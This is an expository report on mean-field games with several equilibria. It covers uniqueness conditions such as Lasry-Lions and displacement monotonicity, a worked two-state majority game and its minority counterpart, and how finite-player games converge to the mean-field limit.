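# Mean-field games with several equilibria: existence, selection and prediction

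## What a mean-field game is and what counts as an equilibrium

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of decision makers, each of whom is affected by what the population as a whole does but is too small to change it. For example, commuters deciding when to set out in the morning are all affected by traffic, but one car has almost no effect on it. The theory gives a way to compute how such a population changes over time when every member acts in their own interest.

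Two groups independently developed mean-field games in the mid-2000s. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, worked on models from economics and finance. They took the name from statistical physics, where a "mean field" replaces the separate forces that a very large number of particles exert on one of them. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, approached the idea from engineering, with wireless networks, road traffic and competing firms in mind.

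### Nash equilibrium and the trouble with many players

Game theory's usual notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if the players may randomise. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) recounts his proof, which uses Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a compact convex body into itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the map sends to itself. Mean-field equilibria are also fixed points.

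Knowing that an equilibrium exists does not help much in finding it. A game with thirty players and two actions each needs a payoff table of more than a billion entries per player. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2009), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, set out to avoid this exponential growth in the number of players.

Games that unfold over time are harder still. *On the Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) considers N players, each in one of d states, who control how fast they jump between states. Solving the game means finding each player's expected remaining cost at every moment and for every arrangement of the players over the states, which takes N·dᴺ coupled differential equations. With two states and twenty players, there are already about 21 million equations.

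When the players are interchangeable, only the number of players in each state matters, so there are far fewer equations to solve. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, need only 2(N+1) equations for a game with N+1 players and two states. But the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of states, and a thousand opponents can be distributed over ten states in roughly 3 × 10²¹ ways. There is also a practical objection, which motivated Huang and colleagues. To play such an equilibrium, each player would need to know the state and characteristics of everyone else.

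### The mean-field step

In a big enough crowd most of this detail hardly matters to anyone. Suppose a player's costs depend on the others only through how they are distributed over the states. One player's move then shifts the distribution by an amount of order 1/N, and the law of large numbers smooths out the chance element in what all the others do. So let N go to infinity and treat the distribution as a definite function of time, the population path. The calculation goes like this:

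1. Assume a population path that starts from the known initial distribution.
2. Take a single typical player, the representative player, and find the strategy that minimises this player's expected cost while the path stays as assumed.
3. Suppose everybody adopts that strategy, and compute the path that the population would then follow.
4. Compare the two paths. If they coincide, the path is a mean-field equilibrium.

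Steps 2 and 3 together make up the best-response map, which turns an assumed path into the path that optimal responses to it would produce. Write it Φ. A mean-field equilibrium is a path m with Φ(m) = m, that is, a fixed point of Φ. (Huang and colleagues keep the name "best response map" for step 2 alone and have a separate map for step 3, but they too look for a fixed point of the two combined.)

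In step 2, the representative player takes the path as given because one person cannot move it. In step 3 everybody moves, and the path may move a long way. The players jointly produce a path that none of them can alter alone, so an equilibrium need not be good for the population. Players who could agree on a joint plan might all end up with lower costs.

### The two-state majority game

The rest of this report illustrates these ideas with a game small enough to solve by hand. Cecchin and colleagues analysed it in full, following numerical work by Gomes, Velho and Wolfram on games of the same kind.

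Each player is in state +1 or state −1. Let m(t) be the mean state at time t, so m = 1 if everybody is in +1, m = −1 if everybody is in −1, and m = 0 if the population splits evenly. The game lasts from time 0 to time T, and the starting mean m₀ is known. At each moment a player chooses a switching rate a ≥ 0 and jumps to the other state with probability about a·h over a short interval of length h. Switching at rate a has a cost of a²/2 per unit of time, and a player in state x at time T has a final cost of −x·m(T). A player in the majority state at time T therefore receives a reward of |m(T)|, and a player in the minority state has a cost of the same size. The other players' states affect a player's cost only at time T.

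Take the representative player's problem. Let u(t, x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onward for a player now in state x, and let

z(t) = u(t, −1) − u(t, +1)

be the advantage of being in +1. If z is positive, a player in −1 gains z by jumping. Choosing rate a brings an expected gain of a·z per unit of time at a cost of a²/2, and the best choice is a = z. A player in +1 has no reason to jump and chooses a = 0. If z is negative, the roles are reversed and the players in +1 jump at rate |z|. Putting these choices into the equations for u gives the equation for values:

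dz/dt = z|z|/2, with z(T) = 2m(T).

The end condition comes straight from the final costs, since a player in −1 pays m(T) and a player in +1 pays −m(T).

Now the population. With z positive, the share (1 − m)/2 of players in −1 leaves at rate z, and each departure shifts that player's state by 2, so m rises at the speed z(1 − m). The case of negative z is the mirror image, and one formula covers both:

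dm/dt = z − m|z|, with m(0) = m₀.

The equation for z runs backward from time T because the value of a state depends on what happens later, while the equation for m runs forward from time 0 because where people are depends on what they have done so far.

### Why there can be several solutions

Initially, m is known but z is not. Instead, z(T) is given as a function of m(T), which is not known until the population has moved. If z(0) were known too, the two equations would allow only one future. With one condition at each end, they can allow several, just as a ball thrown at a given speed can often reach the same spot by a low throw or a high one.

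In the majority game everything comes down to one number, the final mean M = m(T). Assume a value for it, and the backward equation gives

z(t) = 2M / (1 + |M|(T − t)).

Feed this into the forward equation and, for positive M, the population ends at

1 − (1 − m₀)/(1 + M·T)².

Negative M gives the mirror image, and M = 0 leaves the population at m₀. This is the best-response map of the majority game, reduced to a map from an assumed final mean to the resulting final mean.

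For example, if the players start evenly split, the horizon is T = 2 and everyone expects a final mean of M = 0.5 (75% of players in +1), then players in −1 switch at a rate that rises from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the end. The resulting final mean is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, with 87.5% of players in +1. This differs from the mean they expected, so it is not an equilibrium.

The guess M = 0 does pass. If everybody expects the split to stay even, neither state has an advantage, so nobody switches and the split stays even. The guess of 0.5, however, produced a larger majority for +1 than people expected. Since the final mean can never exceed 1, some guess above 0.5 must reproduce itself exactly, and by symmetry so must one below −0.5. With a long enough horizon, the game has exactly three equilibria.

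### Back to a finite number of players

Real populations are finite, so an equilibrium of the infinite-player mean-field game is of interest only if we can learn something from it about the finite N-player game that the mean-field game is meant to approximate. The approximate Nash equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium, links the two games. It is a list of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

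For the majority game, the link can be proved in a few lines. Let N players draw their starting states independently with mean m₀, and let each one's final cost depend on the average state of the other N − 1. Pick any mean-field equilibrium, with final mean M, and have everyone use its switching rates, which depend only on the time and the player's own state. Suppose one player, who can see everyone else's state, deviates. The others do not react, so their final states are N − 1 independent draws with mean M, and their average differs from M by at most 1/√(N − 1) in expectation. If the average were exactly M, the deviator could gain nothing, because the equilibrium rates are the best response to M. Since x is either +1 or −1, an error in the average changes the final cost by at most the size of the error. A deviation can therefore gain at most 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.1 with 101 players and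 0.01 with 10,001, in a game where final costs range from −1 to 1.

The same rate holds much more widely. Cecchin and Fischer (2017), in *Probabilistic Approach to Finite State Mean Field Games*, bound the error by a constant divided by √N for games with any finite number of states, under mild conditions on the jump rates and costs. Huang and colleagues had already found an error of order 1/√N for players who move continuously along a line. Hajek and Livesay add a converse for their two-state games, so that a path is a mean-field equilibrium exactly when, for every ε > 0, the optimal responses to it form an ε-Nash equilibrium once N is large enough.

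The proof holds for any equilibrium, so it applies to all three equilibria of the majority game, including the one in which an evenly split population stays still.

An approximate equilibrium of the N-player game need not lie close to a true Nash equilibrium. Suppose every player picks left or right, and left pays one cent more whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium has everybody on the left. Everybody on the right is an approximate equilibrium with an error of one cent, yet it is as far from the true one as possible. Etessami and Yannakakis show that, even for a doubly exponentially small ε, some three-player games with a single Nash equilibrium have an ε-Nash equilibrium at almost the maximum possible distance from it, measured by the probabilities with which players choose their actions.

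In any one finite game, approximate equilibria are close to true ones if ε is small enough. But how small ε must be depends on the game, and here the game changes every time N grows.

Cecchin and colleagues prove that the N-player majority game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for every N when players may react to one another's current states. Three different population paths therefore cannot all be close to that equilibrium.

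How much this matters depends on whether players act on small gains. If they ignore gains below some small threshold, every mean-field equilibrium is a believable description of a large finite game. If they pursue every gain, however small, only the true equilibria of the finite game count, and an error bound that shrinks with N is not enough to determine which mean-field equilibria those resemble.

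### What players can react to, and what chance does

That single Nash equilibrium came with a condition on what the players may react to. Lacker (2018), in *On the Convergence of Closed-Loop Nash Equilibria to the Mean Field Game*, sets out the two standard choices. A closed-loop strategy gives a player's action as a function of the time and the current states of all players, though a wider version lets it use the whole history of states. An open-loop strategy gives the action as a function of the random noise in the game, not of the players' states.

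Open-loop and closed-loop strategies differ in how the other players respond when someone deviates. Suppose a player in the majority game jumps to +1 when the equilibrium strategy would not have them do so. Under closed-loop strategies, the others see a slightly higher average and may change their switching rates, so the deviator has to take their reactions into account. Under open-loop strategies, the others don't react. With finitely many players, the two kinds of strategy can lead to quite different equilibria. In an infinite population, one player's deviation doesn't change the average, so the definition of mean-field equilibrium doesn't need the distinction. It matters again when we ask what large finite games converge to.

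There are also two kinds of randomness, and Lacker (2014), in *A General Characterization of the Mean Field Limit for Stochastic Differential Games*, writes both into a single equation for the state Xⁱ of player i:

dXⁱ = b dt + σ dWⁱ + σ₀ dB.

The term b is the drift, which the player partly controls. Wⁱ is individual noise, a random shock to player i alone. B is common noise, a shock to all players at once. The factors σ and σ₀ set the strengths of Wⁱ and B.

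Individual noise averages out in a large population. The majority game has this kind of noise, since a player who chooses rate a controls how soon the jump comes on average but not exactly when. With infinitely many players, the share that jumps is still exactly the share the rates imply, so m(t) is a non-random function of time. Common noise does not average out, because everybody gets the same draw. A snowstorm affects the traffic in a way that one commuter's flat battery does not. With common noise the population path is itself random, so the test in step 4 becomes whether the distribution of the representative player's state, given the common shocks so far, matches the population's. The majority game as described here has no common noise.

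Lasry and Lions described the problems in their founding paper as having essentially unique solutions. Where that holds, only one path passes the test, and the theory predicts that path. When several paths pass, the test doesn't determine which one a population will follow. In the majority game, for example, consider a player in state −1 when the population is evenly split and plenty of time is left. The player has to choose a switching rate now, but the right rate depends on M, and the rules of the game allow more than one value of M. Graber (2025), in *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium for a Certain Class of Mean Field*, states that without uniqueness a player has no rational way of selecting a strategy.

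## Why the theory usually assumes one equilibrium

Most authors avoid this difficulty by working with games in which it can't arise. Graber observes that in most of the literature, authors try to prove that a game has a unique equilibrium and then to relate that equilibrium to N-player games. To prove uniqueness, they need some condition on the players' costs, and the one they use most comes from Lasry and Lions.

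### The Lasry-Lions condition

Let G(x, m) be the final cost of a player in state x when the population ends with distribution m, and write m_x for the share of the population in state x. The cost G is Lasry-Lions monotone if, for any two distributions m and m′,

Σₓ [G(x, m) − G(x, m′)] · (m_x − m′_x) ≥ 0.

If the running cost also depends on the population, it has to satisfy the same inequality. For players who move along a line or in space, an integral replaces the sum.

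Suppose the population changes from m′ to m. The first factor is positive for states whose cost has risen, and the second is positive for states that have gained players. So the inequality holds when, on balance, cost rises in the states that gain players. For example, if the cost of a state is the share of players in it, the sum is Σₓ (m_x − m′_x)², which is never negative. A cost term that depends only on x doesn't affect the sum because it cancels in the first factor. A term that depends only on m doesn't affect it either, because the changes in the shares add up to zero.

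In the majority game, the final cost is −x·m, where m is now the mean state, and the shares in +1 and −1 are (1 + m)/2 and (1 − m)/2. The sum is −(m − m′)², as Cecchin and colleagues point out, so the game violates the condition for every pair of different distributions.

Reversing the sign makes the final cost x·m, and we call the result the minority game. A player in the majority at time T has a final cost of |m(T)|, and a player in the minority has a final cost of −|m(T)|. Drivers choosing between two roads are in roughly this position when each prefers the emptier one. The sum is now (m − m′)², so the condition holds.

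### The uniqueness proof

The minority game has the same equations as the majority game, dz/dt = z|z|/2 for the advantage z of being in state +1 and dm/dt = z − m|z| for the mean m. The only difference is the sign of the end condition, which is z(T) = −2m(T).

Suppose there are two equilibria, (z₁, m₁) and (z₂, m₂), with the same starting mean.

1. **Pair the differences.** Lasry and Lions multiply the difference in the players' values by the difference in the populations and sum over the states. With two states, the result is −½(z₁ − z₂)(m₁ − m₂). The factor of −½ doesn't matter, so take D(t) = (z₁ − z₂)(m₁ − m₂).
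2. **Look at the two ends.** At time 0 the means are equal, so D(0) = 0. At time T, the end condition gives D(T) = −2(m₁(T) − m₂(T))², which is negative unless the final means are equal. This is the only step that uses monotonicity.
3. **Differentiate in time.** If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, the product rule and the equations above give dD/dt = (z₁ − z₂)²·(1 − (m₁ + m₂)/2). If both are negative, the last factor is 1 + (m₁ + m₂)/2. Neither expression can be negative, because means lie between −1 and 1. If the signs differ, write z₁ = a and z₂ = −b with a and b at least zero. The derivative is then (a + b)² + (m₁ + m₂)(b² − a²)/2 − ab(m₁ − m₂). It is linear in each mean, so its smallest value occurs where both means are 1 or −1. The values there are 2b(a + b), 2a(a + b), a² + b² and a² + b² + 4ab, and none is negative.
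4. **Obtain the contradiction.** D starts at zero and never falls, so it cannot end below zero. But it does end below zero if the final means differ. So they are equal, which makes z₁(T) and z₂(T) equal too. The backward equation then gives the same z at every time, and the forward equation gives the same m.

Step 3 has an economic meaning. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, a player in −1 whose best switching rate is z₁ loses (z₁ − z₂)²/2 per unit of time by using z₂ instead. Up to a factor of 2, dD/dt is the sum of what the players in each equilibrium would lose per unit of time by using the other equilibrium's rates. This holds for any final cost, so step 3 also works for the majority game. In that game, however, step 2 gives D(T) = +2(m₁(T) − m₂(T))², so D can rise from zero to a positive number without contradiction.

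For players who move in continuous space, the same calculation gives an energy identity in which the squared gap between switching rates becomes the squared gap between the gradients of the two value functions, weighted by the average of the two populations. Cardaliaguet and Delarue (2022) use this identity to study long horizons in *Selected topics in mean field games*.

The best-response map is a quicker way to check that the minority game has only one equilibrium. If everyone expects a final mean M > 0, players leave +1, and the actual final mean is −1 + (1 + m₀)/(1 + MT)². The more crowded players expect +1 to be, the fewer end up there, so the map slopes downward and can meet the line "result = guess" only once. With m₀ = 0.5 (75% start in +1) and T = 2, the only equilibrium has M ≈ 0.087, which means about 54% end in +1.

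The proof requires each player to have a single best response. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) gives an example where this fails. Let φ be a positive, bounded function that is symmetric about a point x₀ and lower somewhere on either side, such as a hill with its top at x₀. A player who ends at x has a cost of φ(x) times the population's average of φ. This cost is Lasry-Lions monotone, because the integral in the monotonicity condition is the square of the difference between the two populations' averages of φ. Suppose all players start at x₀, with no noise and a long enough horizon. Moving a certain distance left and moving the same distance right are then both best responses for each player, and any split of the population between the two is an equilibrium, including everyone going the same way. The average of φ is the same in all these equilibria,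 so the players' costs are too. Monotonicity therefore determines the costs in this example but not where the players go. Individual noise usually removes such ties, and they do not occur in the two-state games, because the best switching rate is always |z| for one state and zero for the other.

### Other ways to get a single equilibrium

According to lecture notes by Cardaliaguet and Porretta from around 2019, quoted by Graber and Mészáros, Lasry-Lions monotonicity was then the only general criterion for uniqueness over horizons of any length. Researchers have since found several others. When a single number M describes the equilibrium, as in the majority game, all these criteria can be understood as ensuring that the graph of the best-response map crosses the line "result = guess" exactly once.

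**Short horizons and weak coupling.** When we multiply the final cost of the majority game by a factor c and start from an even split, a guess M > 0 leads to a final mean of 1 − 1/(1 + cMT)². This curve is steepest at M = 0, where its slope is 2cT. If cT is below ½, any change in the guess changes the final mean by less, so M = 0 is the only equilibrium. Players with little time or little at stake do not move far enough to make any other guess come true. Graber and Mészáros note that uniqueness over short horizons needs hardly any assumptions about the costs, so they look for conditions that work however long the game lasts.

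**Displacement monotonicity.** This condition is for players whose states are positions in space. For any two random positions X₁ and X₂, with distributions m₁ and m₂, it says that

E[(∂ₓG(X₁, m₁) − ∂ₓG(X₂, m₂)) · (X₁ − X₂)] ≥ 0,

where ∂ₓG is the rate at which the cost rises as the player's own position changes. The Lasry-Lions condition compares how many players are at each place, whereas this one follows each player from one position to another and checks that the cost rises more steeply in the direction of the move. Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity*, prove that it forces G to be convex in the player's own position. They credit the first use in mean-field games to Ahuja, who had a nearly equivalent condition under a different name.

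A small example satisfies the displacement condition but not the Lasry-Lions one. Players move along a line for a time T, and moving at speed v costs v²/2 per unit of time. The final cost is ½(x − M)², where M is the population's average final position, so everybody wants to end up near the average. The Lasry-Lions integral is −(M₁ − M₂)², which is negative whenever M₁ ≠ M₂. The displacement expression is E|X₁ − X₂|² − (M₁ − M₂)², which is the variance of X₁ − X₂ and cannot be negative. A player who starts at x does best to end at (x + TM)/(1 + T). Averaging over the population gives M = (m₀ + TM)/(1 + T), whose only solution is M = m₀, the average starting position. The equilibrium is unique even though players imitate one another, because the cost of moving makes a player's best final position change by less than M does.

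The opposite case is a cost g(x) that does not depend on the population. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) uses it to show that the Lasry-Lions condition does not imply displacement monotonicity, since g is always Lasry-Lions monotone but is displacement monotone only if it is convex. A cost with two separate local minima, for example, meets only the Lasry-Lions condition. Gangbo and colleagues give a general way to construct costs that are displacement monotone but not Lasry-Lions monotone. They take any smooth cost with bounded second derivatives that violates the Lasry-Lions condition and add C|x|² for a large enough C. This makes the cost displacement monotone, but it still violates the Lasry-Lions condition because adding a term that depends only on x does not affect that condition.

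Similar examples exist for games in which players respond to the others' actions as well as their positions. *New Uniqueness Results For A Mean Field Game Of Controls* (2024) gives an example with running cost x² + v² + xQ, where Q is the average speed of the population. This example is displacement monotone but not Lasry-Lions monotone.

Very strong interaction can also make the equilibrium unique, because a curve that is steeper than the line "result = guess" everywhere can cross it only once. Change the final cost of the imitation example to ½(x − 3M)², so that players aim for three times the average. With T = 1, the best-response map is (m₀ + 3M)/2, with a slope of 3/2, and the only equilibrium is M = −m₀. If the population starts with an average of 1, it ends with an average of −1, because players who expect −1 aim for −3 and the cost of moving stops them halfway. The game is submodular,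 meaning that players gain by moving in the same direction as the others. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, report that uniqueness returns in such games once the interaction is strong enough. In the majority game it never returns, however large the reward, because the final mean has to stay between −1 and 1, and a curve with a slope above one throughout would leave that range.

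**Anti-monotonicity.** Mou and Zhang expressed the idea of strong interaction as a condition on the costs. *Weak solutions to the master equation of potential mean field games* (2022) lists this condition as distinct from both the Lasry-Lions and the displacement conditions. Graber and Mészáros explain that it requires more than reversing the sign of an inequality, which is all the majority game does. The reversed effect must also be large enough, and the rest of the game must have a particular structure. The example with 3M shows why a large effect is not enough by itself. With T = ½, its best-response map has a slope of exactly 1, and there is no equilibrium unless m₀ = 0.

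Graber and Mészáros add two conditions that apply directly to the best-response map instead of to the costs. For a game with one unknown number M, one of them reduces to the slope of the map staying below 1, and its reversed version to the slope staying above 1. They prove that none of the four conditions (these two, the Lasry-Lions condition and the displacement condition) implies another, and they expect that more remain to be found. *The global well-posedness for master equations of mean field games of controls* (2026) gives a form of the Lasry-Lions condition for games of controls that seems weaker than the one used earlier.

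### What a unique equilibrium makes possible

**A value function for the whole game.** If there is one equilibrium from every starting point, then a player's expected cost is a definite function U(t, x, m) of the time, the player's own state and the current distribution. To find its value, solve the game that starts at time t from m, and read off the cost of a player in x. The equation that U satisfies is the master equation. In the minority game it is enough to know the advantage Z(t, m) of being in +1. Along an equilibrium path z(t) = Z(t, m(t)), so the chain rule turns the two equations of the game into one:

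∂Z/∂t + (Z − m|Z|) · ∂Z/∂m = Z|Z|/2, with Z(T, m) = −2m.

A player who knows Z does not need to forecast the crowd. With m = 0.5 and two units of time left, Z is about −0.15, so players in +1 should leave at a rate of 0.15. Cardaliaguet and Delarue show that the master equation has exactly one solution with bounded, well-behaved derivatives if the costs are smooth and Lasry-Lions monotone. Gangbo and colleagues show that a smooth solution exists for any time horizon under displacement monotonicity. Without such a condition, the solution is smooth for a short time and may then develop jumps.

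Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions used the smooth solution U to compare the mean-field game with the closed-loop equilibrium of the N-player game. They insert U into the N-player equations and find that it solves each one up to an error of order 1/N. These N errors could add up, but the individual noise has a stabilising effect, and the players' costs end up within a constant times 1/N of U. The players' paths also converge. In d dimensions, with d at least three, the error in the paths is of order N^(−1/d), so halving it in three dimensions takes eight times as many players. In one or two dimensions the error is nearly 1/√N.

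This slow rate comes from sampling, because N random points represent a smooth distribution only roughly, even if there is no game. The strategic part of the error, which comes from players reacting to one another, is only of order 1/N. Delarue, Lacker and Ramanan used this difference to prove a central limit theorem. The population of a large finite game fluctuates around the mean-field path by about 1/√N, and the fluctuations have the same bell-shaped law as those of N particles that follow the strategy given by U. Cecchin and colleagues cite similar theorems by Cecchin and Pelino and by Bayraktar and Cohen for games with finitely many states.

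All of this depends on the smooth solution and the individual noise. A single mean-field equilibrium is not enough, since Graber gives a game with one mean-field equilibrium and several N-player equilibria.

**Convergent algorithms.** A computer can look for an equilibrium by guessing a path, computing the response and adjusting the guess. In the minority game with an even start and T = 2, the equilibrium is M = 0. If each guess is replaced by the response to it, a first guess of 0.1 gives −0.31, then 0.61, then −0.80, and the guesses end up jumping between about 0.87 and −0.87. If each guess moves only a tenth of the way towards the response, the guesses run 0.1, 0.059, 0.033, 0.018 and so on to zero. This damping works because the map from guess to response slopes downward, so the response always lies on the other side of the equilibrium from the guess. Uniqueness alone does not guarantee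 convergence. In the example with 3M, the response to any wrong guess lies on the same side of the equilibrium but farther away, so small steps towards it lead away from the only equilibrium.

Economists often want to know what happens when a tax, a price or a deadline changes. In the minority game with m₀ > 0, the final mean M solves (1 + M)(1 + MT)² = 1 + m₀. The left side grows with both M and T, so a longer horizon always reduces M. Starting from m₀ = 0.5, the final share in +1 falls from 57% for T = 1 to 54% for T = 2. In the majority game, the effect of a longer horizon can't be determined without specifying an equilibrium. From an even start, a longer horizon moves one equilibrium closer to +1 and another closer to −1.

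For monotone games on a periodic space, Cardaliaguet and Delarue present a theorem that the distance from the stationary state at time t is at most K(e^(−ωt) + e^(−ω(T−t))), where the constants K and ω do not depend on the horizon T. Over a long horizon, the population therefore spends most of its time near that state, wherever it starts and whatever the final cost. They describe the long-run behaviour of non-monotone games as poorly understood.

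### An economic model that relies on uniqueness

In *Optimal Policies for Environmental Assets under Spatial Heterogeneity and Global Awareness*, Augeraud, Ghilli and colleagues (2025) use the corresponding mean-field game to select equilibria of a game with finitely many players. In their model, N local authorities each manage a natural asset, such as a forest, that regenerates at a constant rate and suffers random shocks. Each authority chooses how fast to use up its asset. Its benefit depends on its own consumption, the state of its own asset (with weight θ) and the geometric mean of all the assets (with weight η). It discounts the future at rate ρ.

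For identical authorities, they find a closed-loop equilibrium in which everyone depletes at the rate ρ/(1 + θ + η/N) and an open-loop equilibrium with the rate ρ/(1 + θ). They cannot show that the finite game has no other equilibria, but the mean-field game has only one, with the rate ρ/(1 + θ). They regard the two equilibria they found as the meaningful ones of the finite game because the open-loop rate equals the mean-field rate and the closed-loop rate approaches it as N grows.

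Having a single equilibrium makes it possible to draw conclusions about policy. With ρ = 0.04, raising θ from 1 to 3 lowers the depletion rate from 2% to 1%. A planner maximising total welfare would choose a depletion rate of ρ/(1 + θ + η), and a tax of η(1 − 1/N)/ρ on the depletion rate brings the closed-loop equilibrium down to that level. Calculating such a tax requires knowing which equilibrium it is meant to correct.

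The uniqueness argument is easier here than in most games because, in the limit of many authorities, the state of the other assets adds the same amount to an authority's benefit whatever that authority does. The Lasry-Lions integral is therefore zero, and the rate ρ/(1 + θ) is best no matter what the others choose. The model contains a shared good but no crowding or imitation, so the authorities have nothing to coordinate on. The result singles out two equilibria of the finite game that the economists had already found, but it does not exclude others.

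### What monotonicity leaves out

Assuming monotonicity excludes many of the situations people most want to understand. Someone choosing a messaging app wants the one their friends use. Depositors who expect a run on a bank have a reason to join it. In such cases a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it, which is the reverse of the Lasry-Lions condition. Cardaliaguet and Delarue call the condition "rather restrictive" and write that mean-field games without common noise have several solutions more often than not. Cecchin and Dianetti say that multiple equilibria are common in applications, and that the published examples they survey are all games in which players have an incentive to aggregate.

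Defenders of monotonicity can reply that it also makes predictions robust. The minority game has only one self-fulfilling forecast, so the prediction doesn't depend on what the players believed beforehand or where a numerical search began, and a small error in the measured starting mean changes it only a little. Monotonicity also suits the many settings where people avoid crowds, such as roads, fishing grounds and markets with competing sellers. Displacement monotonicity even allows some imitation, as in the example of players who want to be near the average.

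This is a good defence of the assumption when crowding makes players worse off, but it doesn't help with the messaging app. A modeller who gives that game a monotone cost will get a robust prediction for a population that doesn't care about being on the same app. The two-state games differ by one minus sign, and the choice of sign has to be based on evidence about what the players want, not on which sign makes the proof easier.

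## How a mean-field game comes to have several equilibria

In the majority game, the best-response map slopes upward, so it can cross the line "result = guess" more than once. The game is simple enough that we can work out exactly when this happens.

### The majority game solved

For a positive final mean M, the equilibrium condition is

M = 1 − (1 − m₀)/(1 + MT)²,

and negative M gives the mirror image. Cecchin and colleagues multiply this out and put both cases into one equation:

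T²M³ + T(2 − T)M|M| + (1 − 2T)M = m₀.

Every solution is an equilibrium, and every equilibrium is a solution. To count them, suppose that +1 has the initial majority, so m₀ > 0. There is always exactly one solution with M > 0, and in it the majority grows. It remains to see whether the population can also end up on the other side. Write the final mean as −k with k > 0, and the equation becomes

(1 − k)(1 + kT)² = 1 + m₀.

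The left side is 1 at k = 0. If T is at most ½, it falls from there and never reaches 1 + m₀, so −1 cannot win. With a longer horizon it first rises to a peak at k = (2T − 1)/(3T) and then falls to zero at k = 1. The peak lies above 1 by (2T − 1)²(T + 4)/(27T). If this height is less than m₀, there is no solution on the other side. If it equals m₀ there is one, and if it is greater there are two. The game therefore has one, two or three equilibria, and the critical horizon T(m₀) is the solution of

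(2T − 1)²(T + 4)/(27T) = |m₀|.

The critical value of T is ½ when the population starts evenly split and rises to 2 when it starts unanimous. With an even start, the number of equilibria goes from one to three as T passes ½, because M = 0 is always a solution and the two lopsided solutions branch off from it at that point.

At T = 2 the equation shrinks to 4M³ − 3M = m₀. If M = cos θ, the left side is cos 3θ, which makes it easy to solve:

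| Starting mean m₀ | Share starting in +1 | Critical horizon | Equilibrium final means at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.87, 0, −0.87 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.02 | 0.90, −0.07, −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.45 | 0.94, −0.17, −0.77 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 | 1, −0.50 |

Take the population that starts with 60% in +1. With a horizon shorter than 1.02, its only equilibrium is the one in which the majority grows. At 1.02 another appears, with a final mean of −0.34, and as the horizon lengthens it splits into two that move apart. By T = 2 the population has three possible futures:

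- Everybody expects a final mean of 0.90. Players in −1 switch at a rate that rises from 0.64 to 1.80, and 95% of the population ends in +1.
- Everybody expects −0.83. Players in +1 leave at a rate that rises from 0.62 to 1.66, although they start in the majority, and 92% of the population ends in −1.
- Everybody expects −0.07. Players in +1 leave at a rate of 0.12 to 0.13, which is just enough to bring their share down from 60% to 47%.

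Each forecast comes true because the players act on it, and their starting position doesn't determine which forecast they hold. When T = 2, even a population that starts entirely in +1 has an equilibrium in which three quarters of the players leave.

The equilibrium at −0.07 is more sensitive to forecast errors than the other two. The best-response map has a slope of about 3.3 there, so if everybody expected a slightly larger majority for −1, the actual majority would grow by about 3.3 times as much. At 0.90 and −0.83 the slopes are about 0.15 and 0.25, so errors in the forecast shrink. The point at −0.07 is still an equilibrium, though whether a finite population could ever settle near it is a separate question.

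### Company that counts all the time

In the majority game, the other players affect a player's cost only at time T. Hajek and Livesay study a "follow the crowd" game in which the other players affect it at every moment. The states and the cost of switching are the same, but there is no final cost. Instead, each player incurs a cost per unit of time equal to the share of the other players who are in the opposite state. Each player also jumps between the states at random, at a background rate η that nobody controls, so η measures the strength of the individual noise.

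With m for the mean state and z for the advantage of being in +1, the equations of the majority game gain a few terms:

dm/dt = z − m|z| − 2ηm, with m(0) = m₀,

dz/dt = z|z|/2 − m + 2ηz, with z(T) = 0.

When η = 0 and the initial split is even, the products of m and z are negligible as long as both are small, and the equations reduce to dm/dt = z and dz/dt = −m. The point (m, z) then moves around a circle once every 2π units of time. An equilibrium must start with m = 0 and end with z = 0, so unless it stays at the origin, it makes an odd number of quarter turns. On small orbits this takes about π/2, 3π/2, 5π/2 and so on. Larger orbits are slower because of the neglected terms, so each time the horizon passes one of these values, an orbit of the right size and its mirror image appear as new equilibria.

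With background switching the circles become ellipses and the turning slows down. The first extra equilibria appear when T exceeds

T_c = (π − arccos 2η)/√(1 − 4η²),

and the total number from an even start is

1 + 2⌈(T − T_c)√(1 − 4η²)/π⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With η = 0 and T = 10, the horizon has passed 1.57, 4.71 and 7.85 but not 11.0, which gives seven equilibria. Raising η to 0.4 moves T_c from 1.57 to 4.16 and leaves five. As η approaches ½, T_c grows without limit, and from ½ on the even split is the only equilibrium at any horizon.

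The population does not move in one of the seven equilibria, and in two it drifts to one side and stays there. In the other four it swings from side to side. On a path with one crossing, state +1 gains a majority, and z passes through zero when that majority is largest. Players then start to leave the majority state because they expect the majority to move, and because fast switching costs disproportionately more than slow switching, which makes it better to start early. Their leaving brings about the move they expected. This happens twice on the paths with two crossings.

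These equilibria require everyone in the population to expect the same timetable, even though the players have not coordinated on one. That makes them implausible as predictions, although they satisfy the same equilibrium conditions as the others.

The starting position matters more here than in the majority game. Bayraktar and Zhang (2019), in *On non-uniqueness in mean field games*, prove the count above and add a result for uneven starts. If η is below ½ and the initial imbalance |m₀| is at least

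1 − η² − η√(2 + η²),

there is only one equilibrium, however long the horizon. Below this value, the number of equilibria grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. At η = 0.1 the threshold is 0.85, which means 92% of the players in one state, and at η = 0.25 it is 0.58, or 79%.

A conserved quantity explains why large majorities persist. Hajek and Livesay note that H = (m² − 4ηmz + z² − mz|z|)/2 stays constant along every path. Let η = 0 and let everybody start in +1, so m = 1. If players started to leave, z would be negative and H would be ½ + z². But at time T the advantage z is zero, so H is m²/2, which is at most ½. The two values can't be equal, so nobody leaves. The first players to leave would immediately be worse off for being isolated, whereas in the majority game a unanimous population can abandon its state because company before the final time is worth nothing.

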